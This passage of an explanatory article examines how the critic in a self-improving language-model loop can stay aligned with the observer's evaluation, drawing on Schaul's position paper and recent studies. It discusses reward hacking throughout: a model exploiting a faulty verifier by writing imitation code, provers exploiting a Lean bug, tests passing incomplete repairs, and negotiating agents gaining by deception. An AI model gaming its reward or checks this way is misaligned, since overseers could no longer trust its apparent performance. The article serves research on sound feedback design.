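# Keeping a Critic's Feedback Aligned with the Observer's Evaluation in Self-Improving Language Systems

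## The feedback condition in a closed self-improvement loop

A large language model learns from a great deal of text to continue a passage, one word fragment at a time. Developers then train it further for tasks such as answering questions, writing code or proving theorems. Most of this further training used to depend on people, who wrote example answers or chose the better of two replies. Because people can supply only so much of this material, researchers build systems in which the model produces its own practice material and learns from the results. They call this self-improvement when the model gets better.

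Such a system needs a critic, a component that tells good outputs from bad ones. The critic may be a program that checks proofs, a set of software tests or a second language model that grades essays. Training moves the model that produces the outputs towards whatever the critic scores highly. If the critic's assessments differ from those of the people who built the system, the model may keep scoring higher while it gets worse at what they wanted.

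*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, describes in general terms what a closed self-improving system needs from its critic.

### Schaul's closed system

Schaul starts from a system with no inputs or outputs. The system contains an agent, here the language model, which changes over time. An observer outside the system assesses the agent's performance. If performance keeps rising, Schaul calls the system and the observer together an improvement process. The observer matters because the same system can improve for one observer and deteriorate for another.

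The observer can measure but cannot intervene. The observer can watch the agent at its ordinary work, or copy the agent and test the copy on tasks of the observer's choosing. In both cases the result stays outside the system, so the agent cannot learn from it. The agent can learn only from what is inside the system: a loss function, a reward function, a store of preference data or a critic. Schaul calls all of these stand-ins "proxies".

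An improvement process becomes self-improvement when the agent's own outputs influence its later learning. A familiar example is a chess program that plays against itself, since each game becomes training data. Self-improvement is recursive when the agent's outputs are of the same kind as its inputs and some of them become inputs. An agent that reads and writes language fits this description. Schaul calls this case Socratic learning, after the practice of refining knowledge through conversation without collecting observations. He considers the fully closed system the clearest case to reason about, though not the most practical, and expects that anyone who builds a very powerful system will keep checking it and intervening.

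Schaul names three conditions for self-improvement: feedback, coverage and scale. Coverage means that the agent must keep generating experience broad enough to include everything the observer cares about. A perfect critic does not guarantee this. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under one common training algorithm, an agent that never produces a correct answer to a prompt never learns one. Scale means having enough computing power and memory, which Schaul treats as a temporary constraint as long as both keep growing.

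### How a language model learns from feedback

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring its attempts at a task. When the agent is a language model, it receives a prompt in each round and writes several answers. The critic gives each answer a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's internal parameters to make answers with high rewards more probable and answers with low rewards less probable.

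Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares the answers to a single prompt with one another. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, gives an answer's "advantage" as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the agent writes four answers and the critic gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the rest. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected answer about −0.6. If the critic accepts all four, or none, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that prompt.

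When a program can determine whether an answer is right, by comparing it with an answer key or running it against tests, the critic is a verifier. No such program exists for most of what people want from language, and the usual substitute is a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback in two steps. Developers first collect pairs of outputs that people have ranked and fit a reward model that tends to score the preferred output higher. They then train the agent to produce outputs that score higher, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

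A judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to assess outputs. It often uses a rubric, a list of written criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum of the judge's scores on each criterion. A rubric for summaries might give 5 points for stating the main finding, 3 for correct figures and 2 for keeping to one page. A summary that meets the first two criteria but runs over a page earns 8 points.

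All of these signals end in a number, which carries little information about what went wrong. A critique is written feedback, and *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that text can locate an error, name the constraint the answer broke or suggest a repair, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gets a single bit per attempt. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) adds that some reward models already reason in words before they score, but developers typically discard the words and train on the score.

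When Song and colleagues trained a model on an attempt followed by a critique and a revision, the revisions improved but the first attempts hardly did. One of their remedies trains the model to produce the revised answer straight away, so that it doesn't need the critique later. Whether the revision counts as better still depends on a reward. A good critique gives the agent more to learn from, but somebody has to make sure that the reward is right.

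### What the condition demands

Schaul's feedback condition requires that the system keep producing feedback on at least some of the agent's outputs, and that this feedback remain "sufficiently aligned" with the observer's metric, the measure by which the observer assesses the agent. Because the outputs are language, the system needs a critic that can assess language. A critic can meet both requirements at first and fail later, either because it starts giving every output the same verdict or because the agent starts producing outputs that the critic scores wrongly. Schaul considers a badly designed critic that becomes exploitable over time the most common pitfall.

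He adds that feedback should be efficient, meaning not too sparse, noisy or delayed for the agent to learn in the time available. Efficiency and alignment are separate properties. Razin and colleagues measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of output pairs it ranks in the same order as the true reward. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train an agent extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the agent is likely to write. Their lower bound on training time grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold, other things being equal. They also show that the same reward model can separate one agent's outputs well and another's badly, so a builder cannot establish efficiency by examining the critic alone.

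Schaul argues that reinforcement learning corrects an agent's behaviour given the feedback, but doesn't correct the feedback itself. An agent that overrates a chess opening will play it, lose and stop playing it, but the same process won't fix a bad critic. The advantage rule above uses only the critic's rewards, not the observer's metric. When the critic gives 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to the others in its group, training therefore makes the wrong answer more probable. With more experience, the agent only learns more accurately what the critic rewards, including its errors. A designer could add a second critic to correct the first, but the second would also need a standard, and in a closed loop that standard would be another proxy. This is why Schaul puts so much emphasis on how the loop is set up at the start.

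### Signals that fall short

Schaul argues that none of the training methods in use when he wrote provided good enough feedback for Socratic learning, and he discusses three of them.

A language model's initial training uses next-token loss as its feedback signal, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the word that actually comes next in a human text. The signal is grounded because the text does not depend on the model. But a likely continuation is often not a helpful or correct one, so the loss aligns poorly with what people later use the model for. It also cannot lead the model beyond what the texts contain.

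By contrast, Schaul calls live human preferences aligned by definition, but rules them out because they come from people outside the system, so the system would no longer be closed. Calling them aligned by definition is slightly too strong. It holds if the people giving the verdicts are the observer, but hired raters working quickly through a queue may well prefer things that the observer would not.

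Storing such preferences in a reward model closes the system again, but the reward model has learned from comparisons among an earlier agent's outputs. As the agent changes, it writes things unlike anything in those comparisons, and the reward model's scores for them are extrapolations. Schaul considers a cached reward model exploitable, weak on unfamiliar data and liable to become misaligned in the long run.

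Since then developers have come to rely heavily on verifiers for reward, and Gupta and Joshi report that most open reasoning models now use this method. It has extended what closed loops can do in mathematics and programming but has done much less for language at large, which fits Schaul's remark that well-defined, grounded metrics mostly exist for narrow tasks. In their survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe every self-improvement loop as a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgement. They find no signal for creative writing, dialogue or the choice of research questions that is nearly as reliable as running code.

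### The Riemann example

As an example, Schaul imagines a closed system that works on mathematics. The observer's metric is whether the system has found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. The system also contains a formal proof checker such as Lean, a collection C of theorems and conjectures, and a collection L of lemmas that starts empty. The proxy gives the agent a reward of +1 for each verified new proof of a statement in C.

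The agent writes proofs, the checker tests them, and the agent formulates new statements and adds them to L. Over time it may learn to break theorems into parts and state reusable lemmas, and so prove a growing share of C. In Schaul's account, the frontier of proved mathematics eventually reaches the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer stops the system.

In this example, the system could compute the observer's metric itself. If the designer rewarded the agent only for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the proxy would match the metric exactly. It would also be useless, because every attempt before the successful one would earn 0 and every advantage would be zero. Schaul's proxy also rewards proofs of other theorems, which gives up some alignment to gain efficiency. Read literally, the rule rewards each additional proof of the same easy theorem, so an agent could collect rewards indefinitely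 without getting closer to the goal. The checker would not reveal this problem, because all of those proofs would be valid. A designer would presumably prevent it by rewarding each statement only once.

The checker leaves another gap. Gupta and Joshi note that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but cannot certify that the statement expresses the intended problem. They cite an audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings included statements that were vacuously true and others that could not be proved. Experts can read the formal version of one famous conjecture and agree on it, but doing the same for thousands of statements that a program has translated from ordinary mathematical prose is a large job.

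Schaul concedes in a footnote that the choice of mathematics "sidesteps most of the challenge of feedback". The checker assesses every proof in the language the agent uses, remains reliable however many proofs it checks, and keeps the same standard as the agent improves. Both parts of the feedback condition are therefore met almost automatically. An agent that writes legal advice or history has no comparable checker. The mathematics example is good evidence that a closed loop can be coherent, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can build a critic for the rest of language.

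### Necessary or sufficient

In his abstract, Schaul says that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability "as long as" his conditions hold, which makes them sufficient, but the heading of his second section calls them necessary. If aligned feedback is only necessary, a builder who has secured it has removed one obstacle but has no guarantee of success.

The position paper draws its conditions from an analogy with reinforcement learning and argues that they are plausible, but it proves neither claim. The sufficiency claim is also hard to test because each condition includes a word such as "sufficiently" or "enough". Any failure can therefore be attributed to feedback that was not informative enough or coverage that was not broad enough. Some theorists whom Chen and colleagues review hold the opposing view that loops without any outside signal degenerate.

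The necessity claim is easier to test, and in its strict form it fails. Rad and colleagues studied critics that make random errors, accepting some wrong answers and rejecting some right ones. They measure a critic by Youden's index, J, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their mathematical model, wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. A critic that accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.2, and according to the model an agent trained on it ends up as accurate as one trained on a perfect critic, but takes longer to get there. Their experiments with Python programming tasks showed the predicted reversal at zero.

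However, Gupta and Joshi point to one model, Llama-3.1-8B, that collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of the rewards, although its J of 0.4 predicted only slower learning. They add that random errors also lower final accuracy under a fixed training budget. Still, agents can improve using feedback that is often wrong, so the feedback need not be correct on every output. How closely it must align with the observer's evaluation depends on the meaning of "sufficiently," which Schaul does not define.

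### What "sufficiently aligned" could mean

When Schaul discusses coverage, he describes aligned feedback as feedback that never ranks a preferred behaviour below a dispreferred one, which suggests a standard based on ranking. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) defends a similar standard for reward models, called order consistency, which requires the model to put outputs in the right order, regardless of the size of the gaps between them.

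A critic that ranks answers in the same order as the observer is good enough for picking the best of several finished answers, but not for training. An agent is a set of probabilities over answers, and training raises its average score. Suppose three answers are worth 0, 1 and 3 to the observer, and the critic scores them 0, 2 and 3. An agent that always gives the middle answer averages 1 for the observer and 2 for the critic. An agent that gives the worst and the best answers half the time each averages 1.5 for both. Training on this critic can therefore make the agent worse for the observer, even though the critic ranks every answer correctly.

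Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, apply the ranking standard to whole agents. They call a proxy "unhackable" if it never ranks two agents in the opposite order to the true reward, and they offer this as one notion of being "aligned enough". In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom passes the test. A proxy that rewards only the attic fails, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much to the owner. This robot follows fixed plans, but if the comparison includes every possible mixture of behaviours, the only proxies that pass are those that rank all agents exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases in which one of the two rewards is constant. This stricter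 result applies to language models, because they choose words by probability. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and note that real training may never reach the agents that the proxy misranks.

A weaker standard would require only that the best agent by the proxy also be the best by the observer's metric. A proof by Razin and colleagues supports this standard. They show, for a simplified kind of agent, that a reward model that misranks nearly every pair of outputs can raise the true reward faster than a perfectly accurate one. The inaccurate model in their theorem ranks at most a fraction 2/n of pairs correctly, where n is the number of possible outputs. A reward model that puts the best output first and misranks every pair among the rest has exactly this accuracy, which is 0.2% with a thousand outputs.

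A proxy can have several optima, some of them bad. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a verifier designed to accept every correct answer and any answer containing a certain word. An agent that got every sum right was optimal under this verifier, but so was one that got every sum wrong and always used the word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model began writing imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report 85.6% correct answers with a clean verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

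The most permissive standard is a net gain, which requires that training on the proxy leave the agent better by the observer's metric than it was before. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define the corresponding failure, reward hacking. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a "base policy", roughly the agent before training. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive the way they usually do. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising a reasonable proxy leaves the agent with less true reward than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Schaul ends up close to the net-gain standard when he proposes training on many language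 games, under a meta-critic that keeps those whose contribution is "net-positive".

A net gain is the only one of these standards that a builder can realistically hope to meet for open-ended language, but it is also the easiest to misjudge in advance. The verifier that ruined the arithmetic model wrongly accepted very few answers at the start, because the model seldom wrote "python" until training rewarded it for doing so. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the average error rate before training does not predict the outcome, and that the pattern of the errors matters more. In a loop with many rounds, the problem recurs because each round's trained agent is the next round's base policy, and a correlation measured on the old agent's outputs may not hold for the new one's. A claim that a critic is sufficiently aligned is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which agent it applies to and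 how much training that agent is about to undergo.

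## Choosing the source of feedback

The builder of a closed loop first has to decide what will produce the feedback. Chen and colleagues rank the sources in what they call a verification hierarchy. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers come first, followed by execution feedback, which a system gets by running a program and seeing whether it passes its tests. Learned judges, which include reward models and language models that grade, come third. Intrinsic signals, which the agent provides about its own answers, such as its confidence in them, come last.

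Sources higher in this ranking are more reliable but can assess a narrower range of tasks. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but it can assess little beyond formal mathematics and software with a formal specification. A language model can grade any text, but the grade may be wrong. Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the feedback source ranks highest. Their examples are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores each one. FunSearch improved the known bounds for a problem in combinatorics, and AlphaEvolve found faster code for multiplying matrices.

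The survey describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and does not put gains from proof checking and essay grading on a common scale. The pattern may also be partly due to the tasks, since mathematics and programming have not only exact checkers but also large stocks of practice problems and benchmarks that make progress easy to see. One method in the survey is an exception, because it improved a model's programming by training it on its own sampled answers, without a verifier or a teacher. As a default, a builder can still pick the highest source that covers the task and then ask how its feedback could differ from the observer's evaluation.

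Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, name three properties that a good source needs. Its acceptances must track the truth. It must use far fewer resources to check an answer than the agent uses to produce one. And an agent trained against it must not be able to earn rewards systematically for false claims. They argue that only formally grounded domains, such as proof checking, program execution and games with fixed rules, have such sources today. Even in these domains, "truth" means meeting the formal standard, which usually only approximates what the observer wants.

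### Proof checkers

Lean, the proof checker in Schaul's example, is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that each step follows from the rules and accepts or rejects the whole proof. This verdict doesn't depend on how fluent the writing is, and the loop can turn it directly into a reward of 1 or 0.

Few language tasks come with a formal statement. Reddy and Karmakar give "this drug target is promising" as an example of a claim that nobody yet knows how to translate into checkable form. They also warn of a "legibility tax", where a loop that rewards only reasoning in a checkable format may exclude valid intuitions that are hard to formalise.

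Where a formal statement does exist, the person or program that wrote it may have got it wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports the audit of Lean benchmarks that Gupta and Joshi cite for its 4,833 findings. The audit follows a problem from its ordinary wording to its Lean translation, the proof, the kernel's check and the reported score. Its counts do not give an error rate, because several of the audited collections are copies or revisions of the same benchmark, but individual cases show how a translation goes wrong.

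One problem concerned the smallest period of a repeating pattern. The translator wrote that no number smaller than N was a period, but under the Lean definition 0 always counts as one. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, the theorem had a trivial proof. Other errors come from Lean's arithmetic, where subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero (2 − 3 = 0) and division by zero gives 0. A translator who overlooks these conventions changes the problem without any visible sign. An agent that earns rewards on such statements gets better at proving statements other than the intended ones.

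Translation can also hide the agent's mistakes. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that translate mathematical reasoning into Lean, distinguishes "error induction", in which a valid statement becomes false, from "silent correction", in which an invalid statement becomes true. Silent correction is more dangerous in a critic that checks ordinary prose, because if the agent writes a false step and the translator repairs it, the Lean kernel accepts the repaired step and the loop rewards the agent for the false one.

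Simple checks miss many of these changes. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, assembled 2,183 pairs of ordinary-language and Lean statements and labelled those that differed in meaning. Checking that the Lean statement was well formed caught 41.2% of the unfaithful translations, and a language-model judge caught 63.3%. Their own method uses a language model to generate claims that should or should not follow from the original statement, then uses Lean to test whether the same holds for the translation. It caught 89.6% and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful translations. Using the resulting score to choose among candidate translations reduced the rate of unfaithful ones by 47%. These figures come from a workshop paper that tested its method on its own benchmark. The method also depends on a language model's interpretation of the original, so a critic less reliable than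 the kernel must approve the translation before the kernel's guarantee applies.

Human review helps but does not remove the problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, mostly from research mathematics. People who know both Lean and the relevant field review every contribution, but they have still had to fix 291 statements that did not express what the source intended. The project regularly runs automated provers on the collection, and when people inspect the proofs and disproofs, they mainly find wrong statements. An unexpectedly easy success in a training loop is likewise a reason to reread the theorem.

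Sometimes the ordinary wording of a problem is unclear. In January 2026 the AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the wording was vague at the time and that it was uncertain whether the proved version was the one Erdős meant. Lean's kernel could not settle that question. But when experts have agreed on a statement in advance, a proof checker can be very useful even at the frontier of research. Formal proofs against existing statements in *Formal Conjectures* confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a major open problem in algebra.

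The checking software can also have bugs. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, one command could report success without a proof that the kernel had verified in the ordinary way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that this bug affected at least three claimed proofs, all from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs. They expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to find any such loophole that raises the reward. They recommend using patched versions of Lean and checking which axioms each proof uses, since a proof can otherwise assume what it is supposed to prove.

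The safest arrangement is to set the theorems before training, have experts review them, and let the agent write only the proofs. The agent's own lemmas do not need the same review, as long as it gets no reward for them until they help prove a reviewed theorem.

### Tests and other executed checks

A software test runs the agent's program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The reward can be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, or it can be the share of tests that pass. Similar checks work for database queries, numerical answers and mechanical requirements on text, such as a word limit. Tests cover only part of a program's behaviour, and the observer may care about qualities they don't measure, such as whether colleagues can maintain the code.

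SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, shows how hard it is to write good tests. For each of its 500 problems from open-source Python projects, the agent receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and its repair must pass hidden tests. To build the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

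OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) re-examines 138 of these problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4% of the problems had flaws in the tests or description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so correct repairs without that function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description had not requested. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

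The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI selected because its model often failed them. About 82 of those had faults, so the error rate for the full benchmark of 500 is at least about 16%, even though experts had already screened every problem.

Tests of this kind can also reward the wrong ability. One problem required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. In training, such a test would favour agents that have memorised the original repair over agents that can work out a new one.

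Tests also accept work that the observer would reject. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three projects from SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed human-written repairs that the projects had originally accepted, but approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for that inconsistency, METR estimated that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor code quality, some broke other parts of the project and some did not fix the fault. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what they could do.

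METR also asked maintainers to review some changes that had failed the tests, and the maintainers found valid work on only 1 of 27 issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's much higher figure, because METR's sample was small and OpenAI looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are likely to be more common.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken as well, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were so thin that incomplete repairs passed. For 9.4% of the tasks, thin tests were the issue that human engineers identified most often. An automated review with a final human judgement put the figure at 4.1%, which suggests that such tests are easy to overlook.

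In a training loop, tests that are too easy to pass are usually more harmful than tests that are too strict. An agent learns nothing from a test that rejects every correct answer, but it learns to give incomplete answers when a test accepts them, much as happened with the faulty verifier in the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues. A builder with limited time should therefore look first for tests that an incomplete solution could pass.

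### Reward models and judges

For most language tasks, the builder has to rely on another model's assessment. A reward model is suitable when the observer can choose between two outputs more easily than explain the choice, as with fiction or tone of voice, but it needs many such choices as training data. A judge needs only instructions, and the builder can change its standard by rewriting them. But where the instructions leave something open, the judge relies on preferences from its own training, which may not match the observer's.

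Chen and colleagues cite early measurements in which language-model judges agreed with people about 80% of the time but tended to favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own outputs. The model of Rad and colleagues predicts that an agent can learn from a critic with that level of agreement if the errors are random, but these errors follow patterns, some of which an agent can exploit. If longer answers win, for example, training will produce longer answers. The agent cannot exploit a bias towards certain positions because it does not control the order in which the judge reads two answers, and the builder can offset that bias by presenting them in both orders. Since the agreement rate does not show which biases an agent can exploit, a builder also needs to know which features of an output sway the judge and whether the agent can change them.

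A rubric replaces a general question with specific ones, which leaves the judge less room for interpretation. "Does the summary give the number of patients in the trial?" has a more definite answer than "Is the summary accurate?", and a person can check the judge's reply. Chen and colleagues describe methods that break a single overall score into yes-or-no questions for this reason. However, the agent earns nothing for a quality that the rubric omits, and it may satisfy every item with a text that is useless as a whole. Models can now write rubrics too, and the survey reports that these are closing the gap with expert-written ones. This saves labour, but the list of what the observer cares about then comes from a model.

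Some questions remain hard for judges even with detailed instructions. SoundnessBench, a test that Chen and colleagues review, contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with the human reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve leading models rated the proposals too favourably. A loop that used these models to select research ideas would keep too many weak ones. A judge's reliability also depends on how difficult the task is for it. In Reddy and Karmakar's experiments with programming problems, a stronger judge was significantly more robust than a weak one when each picked the best of many answers.

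A learned critic can assess steps as well as final answers. It can therefore penalise an agent that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning, which an answer key would reward. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a process reward model, which scores each step separately, worked better than scoring outcomes alone. People had to label the individual steps for that study, which took substantial effort, and much of the later research aims to automate the labelling. When a task has an answer key, a builder can use the key to check the final answer and a process reward model to penalise lucky guesses.

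### The agent's own confidence

A builder with no other source of feedback can use the agent itself. One method takes the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer and treats a high probability as a sign of quality. Another samples several answers to the same question and rewards those that agree with the majority. If five of eight attempts give 42, those five receive a reward of 1 and the other three receive 0.

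Both methods cost little and need no human labels. Confidence can be measured for any text, but agreement suits only tasks with short answers that a program can compare. Eight essays on the same subject will all differ, and deciding which of them agree would require a judge. The greater weakness is that both signals measure how strongly the model already favours an output, whether or not it is correct. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which confidence-based rewards systematically favoured the model's most confident mistakes.

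Using self-agreement to decide what to check is safer than using it as a reward. The builder can apply human review or a resource-intensive test where the samples disagree, but agreement does not show that review is unnecessary.

### Many narrow games instead of one critic

Schaul proposes training the agent on many "language games" to avoid building a single critic for all of language. He borrows the term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and defines a language game as a set of rules, expressible in code, for an exchange among one or more players that read and write text. At the end, a scoring function gives each player a number. Debate, negotiation and role-play can all take this form.

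Suppose two copies of the agent negotiate over three books and two hats, each with its own private values for the items. A program scores each copy by adding up the value of what it receives, without having to assess the quality of the writing. The copies can keep producing new negotiations for as long as the system runs. The score can still differ from the observer's metric, because a copy that misstates its values convincingly may get a better deal.

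A single game of this kind teaches a narrow skill, so Schaul wants many of them. He argues that writing a reliable scoring function for each narrow game is much easier than finding one for everything people do with language. A scheduler selects the games the agent plays, and a meta-critic evaluates which ones are worth keeping. A game does not have to match the observer's metric perfectly, as long as playing it does more good than harm.

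Schaul argues that a meta-critic can be less precise than a general critic. If an agent plays 200 games 10,000 times each, a general critic has to assess two million exchanges, while the meta-critic makes 200 decisions, each with evidence from thousands of exchanges. The meta-critic can also let the agent play a game for some time before looking at the effect. Schaul thinks it may be much easier to notice bad behaviour afterwards than to design a game that prevents it. For example, a slight tendency to exaggerate would be hard to see in one negotiation but could be obvious in 10,000.

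But the agent still learns from all two million game scores. The argument works best if the scoring functions have different faults, so that their effects partly cancel. If half the games use the same language model as a judge, and that model gives long answers higher scores, all of those games will push the agent towards longer answers. Each game may look beneficial on balance, so the meta-critic will keep them all unless it compares them and finds the common fault.

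The meta-critic also needs a standard for judging games. Whether a game does more good than harm depends on the observer's metric, which a closed system does not contain. Schaul suggests that a set of validation tasks, if available, could guide the choice of games. But the validation score is also a proxy for the observer's metric, so selecting games by that score will favour any game that raises it, including games that teach the agent to exploit quirks in the validation tasks.

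Schaul concedes this difficulty for agents that generate their own games. Because a game's rules can be code, a language model can invent new games and then choose which of them to play. He acknowledges that inventing and choosing games lacks the well-defined feedback of the individual games. He leaves open whether an established measure such as learning progress, the rate at which the agent's scores improve, would keep the agent aligned. An agent that discovers a flaw in a scoring function improves very quickly, so a scheduler that favours learning progress would give the flawed game more time. The same objection applies to games that people designed, whenever the system decides which ones to keep.

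Experiments with self-play suggest that selection cannot make up for poor scoring. In R-Zero, one of the systems that Chen and colleagues review, one copy of a language model poses problems at the limit of what another copy can solve, and both improve without any problems written by people. Chen and colleagues report that such self-play works remarkably well where a program can verify the answers. They also describe a systematic study which found that these loops collapse by default unless the designer both controls which data enter training and ties the reward to something outside the model. Choosing data is roughly the meta-critic's task, while grounding the reward is the task of each game's scoring function. If the result carries over to language games, a good meta-critic would not rescue games with ungrounded scores. Chen and colleagues also report a failure of selection, in which problem-posing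 models tend to settle on a narrow band of problems that satisfy their reward.

Schaul's proposal is more convincing if the loop does not have to be fully closed. A person could review 200 games, whereas no observer can assess two million exchanges. For a system that is not fully closed, Schaul suggests showing the designers a readable description of each game and a graph of the agent's progress in it. The observer could then serve as the meta-critic, although this would let new information into the system.

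### Matching sources to tasks

Many tasks have some parts that a program can check and others that need judgement, and a builder can use a different source of feedback for each. For example, a research summary might have to pass a program's check of its length and figures before a judge assesses its clarity. The table gives a starting point for common tasks.

| Task | Source of feedback | What can still go wrong |
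|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems already stated in Lean | Proof checker | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Mathematical reasoning in prose | Answer key, with a process reward model for the steps | Lucky guesses; errors in the step scores |
| Repairing or writing software | Tests, then a judge or human review for code quality | Tests reject valid work or accept incomplete work |
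| Summaries, reports and advice | Judge with a rubric, plus program checks on length and figures | The rubric omits something important; the judge rewards length |
| Fiction and conversation | Reward model trained on the observer's own choices | New outputs fall outside the training comparisons |
| Negotiation and similar exchanges | The game's scoring function | Deception or other unwanted tactics raise the score |
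| Short questions without an answer key | Agreement among samples, with human spot checks | The agent repeats the same mistake consistently |
| Choosing research questions | Human judgement; model judges only as an aid | Model judges overrate weak proposals |

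## Testing a critic against the observer before training starts

After choosing a source of feedback, a builder can compare it with the observer's verdicts before the agent learns from it. This does not break the rule against outside information, because the loop is not yet running. For the test, the observer and the critic each judge the same set of outputs. Comparing their verdicts takes only simple arithmetic, but it is easy to choose the wrong outputs or rely on the wrong statistic.

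### Collecting the observer's verdicts

The builder begins by writing down the observer's metric precisely enough that two people applying it to the same output would usually agree. For an agent that summarises medical trials, "accurate and useful" is too vague. The builder might instead write that a summary is flawed if it gives a wrong figure or claims more than the trial showed, and that plain style is not a flaw. The builder should also explain how to weigh a small error against a missing result, since the critic will have to make the same trade-off.

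The observer then assesses a sample of outputs without seeing the critic's verdicts. If several people share the work, two of them should assess some of the same outputs, because how often they agree indicates how much agreement to expect from a critic. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many repairs that their own projects had accepted, so a critic that disagreed with one of them was not necessarily wrong.

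The test should use outputs from the agent that the loop will train, answering the kind of prompts that the loop will use. Using an existing collection of ranked answers saves labour but can give misleading results. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for one small agent, with a stronger reward model standing in for the observer. The reward model trained only on an existing collection ranked 76.2% of that collection's pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs that the agent had written. The one trained only on the agent's outputs did worse on the collection (63.0%) but better on the agent's outputs (66.0%). Across their experiments, reward models that did well on the collection but badly on the agent's outputs trained agents poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

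Training will also change what the agent writes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes an agent towards outputs that were rare in the critic's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. The builder can find some of these outputs before training by having the agent write many answers to each prompt and selecting those the critic scores highest. The observer should assess these as well as a random sample, and the builder should report the results for the two groups separately. Neither group shows what the agent will write after long training, so the builder has to repeat the comparison while the loop runs.

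### Four ways to measure agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of output pairs that the critic puts in the same order as the observer. Five answers to one prompt form ten pairs, and a critic that misorders two of those pairs has an accuracy of 80%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

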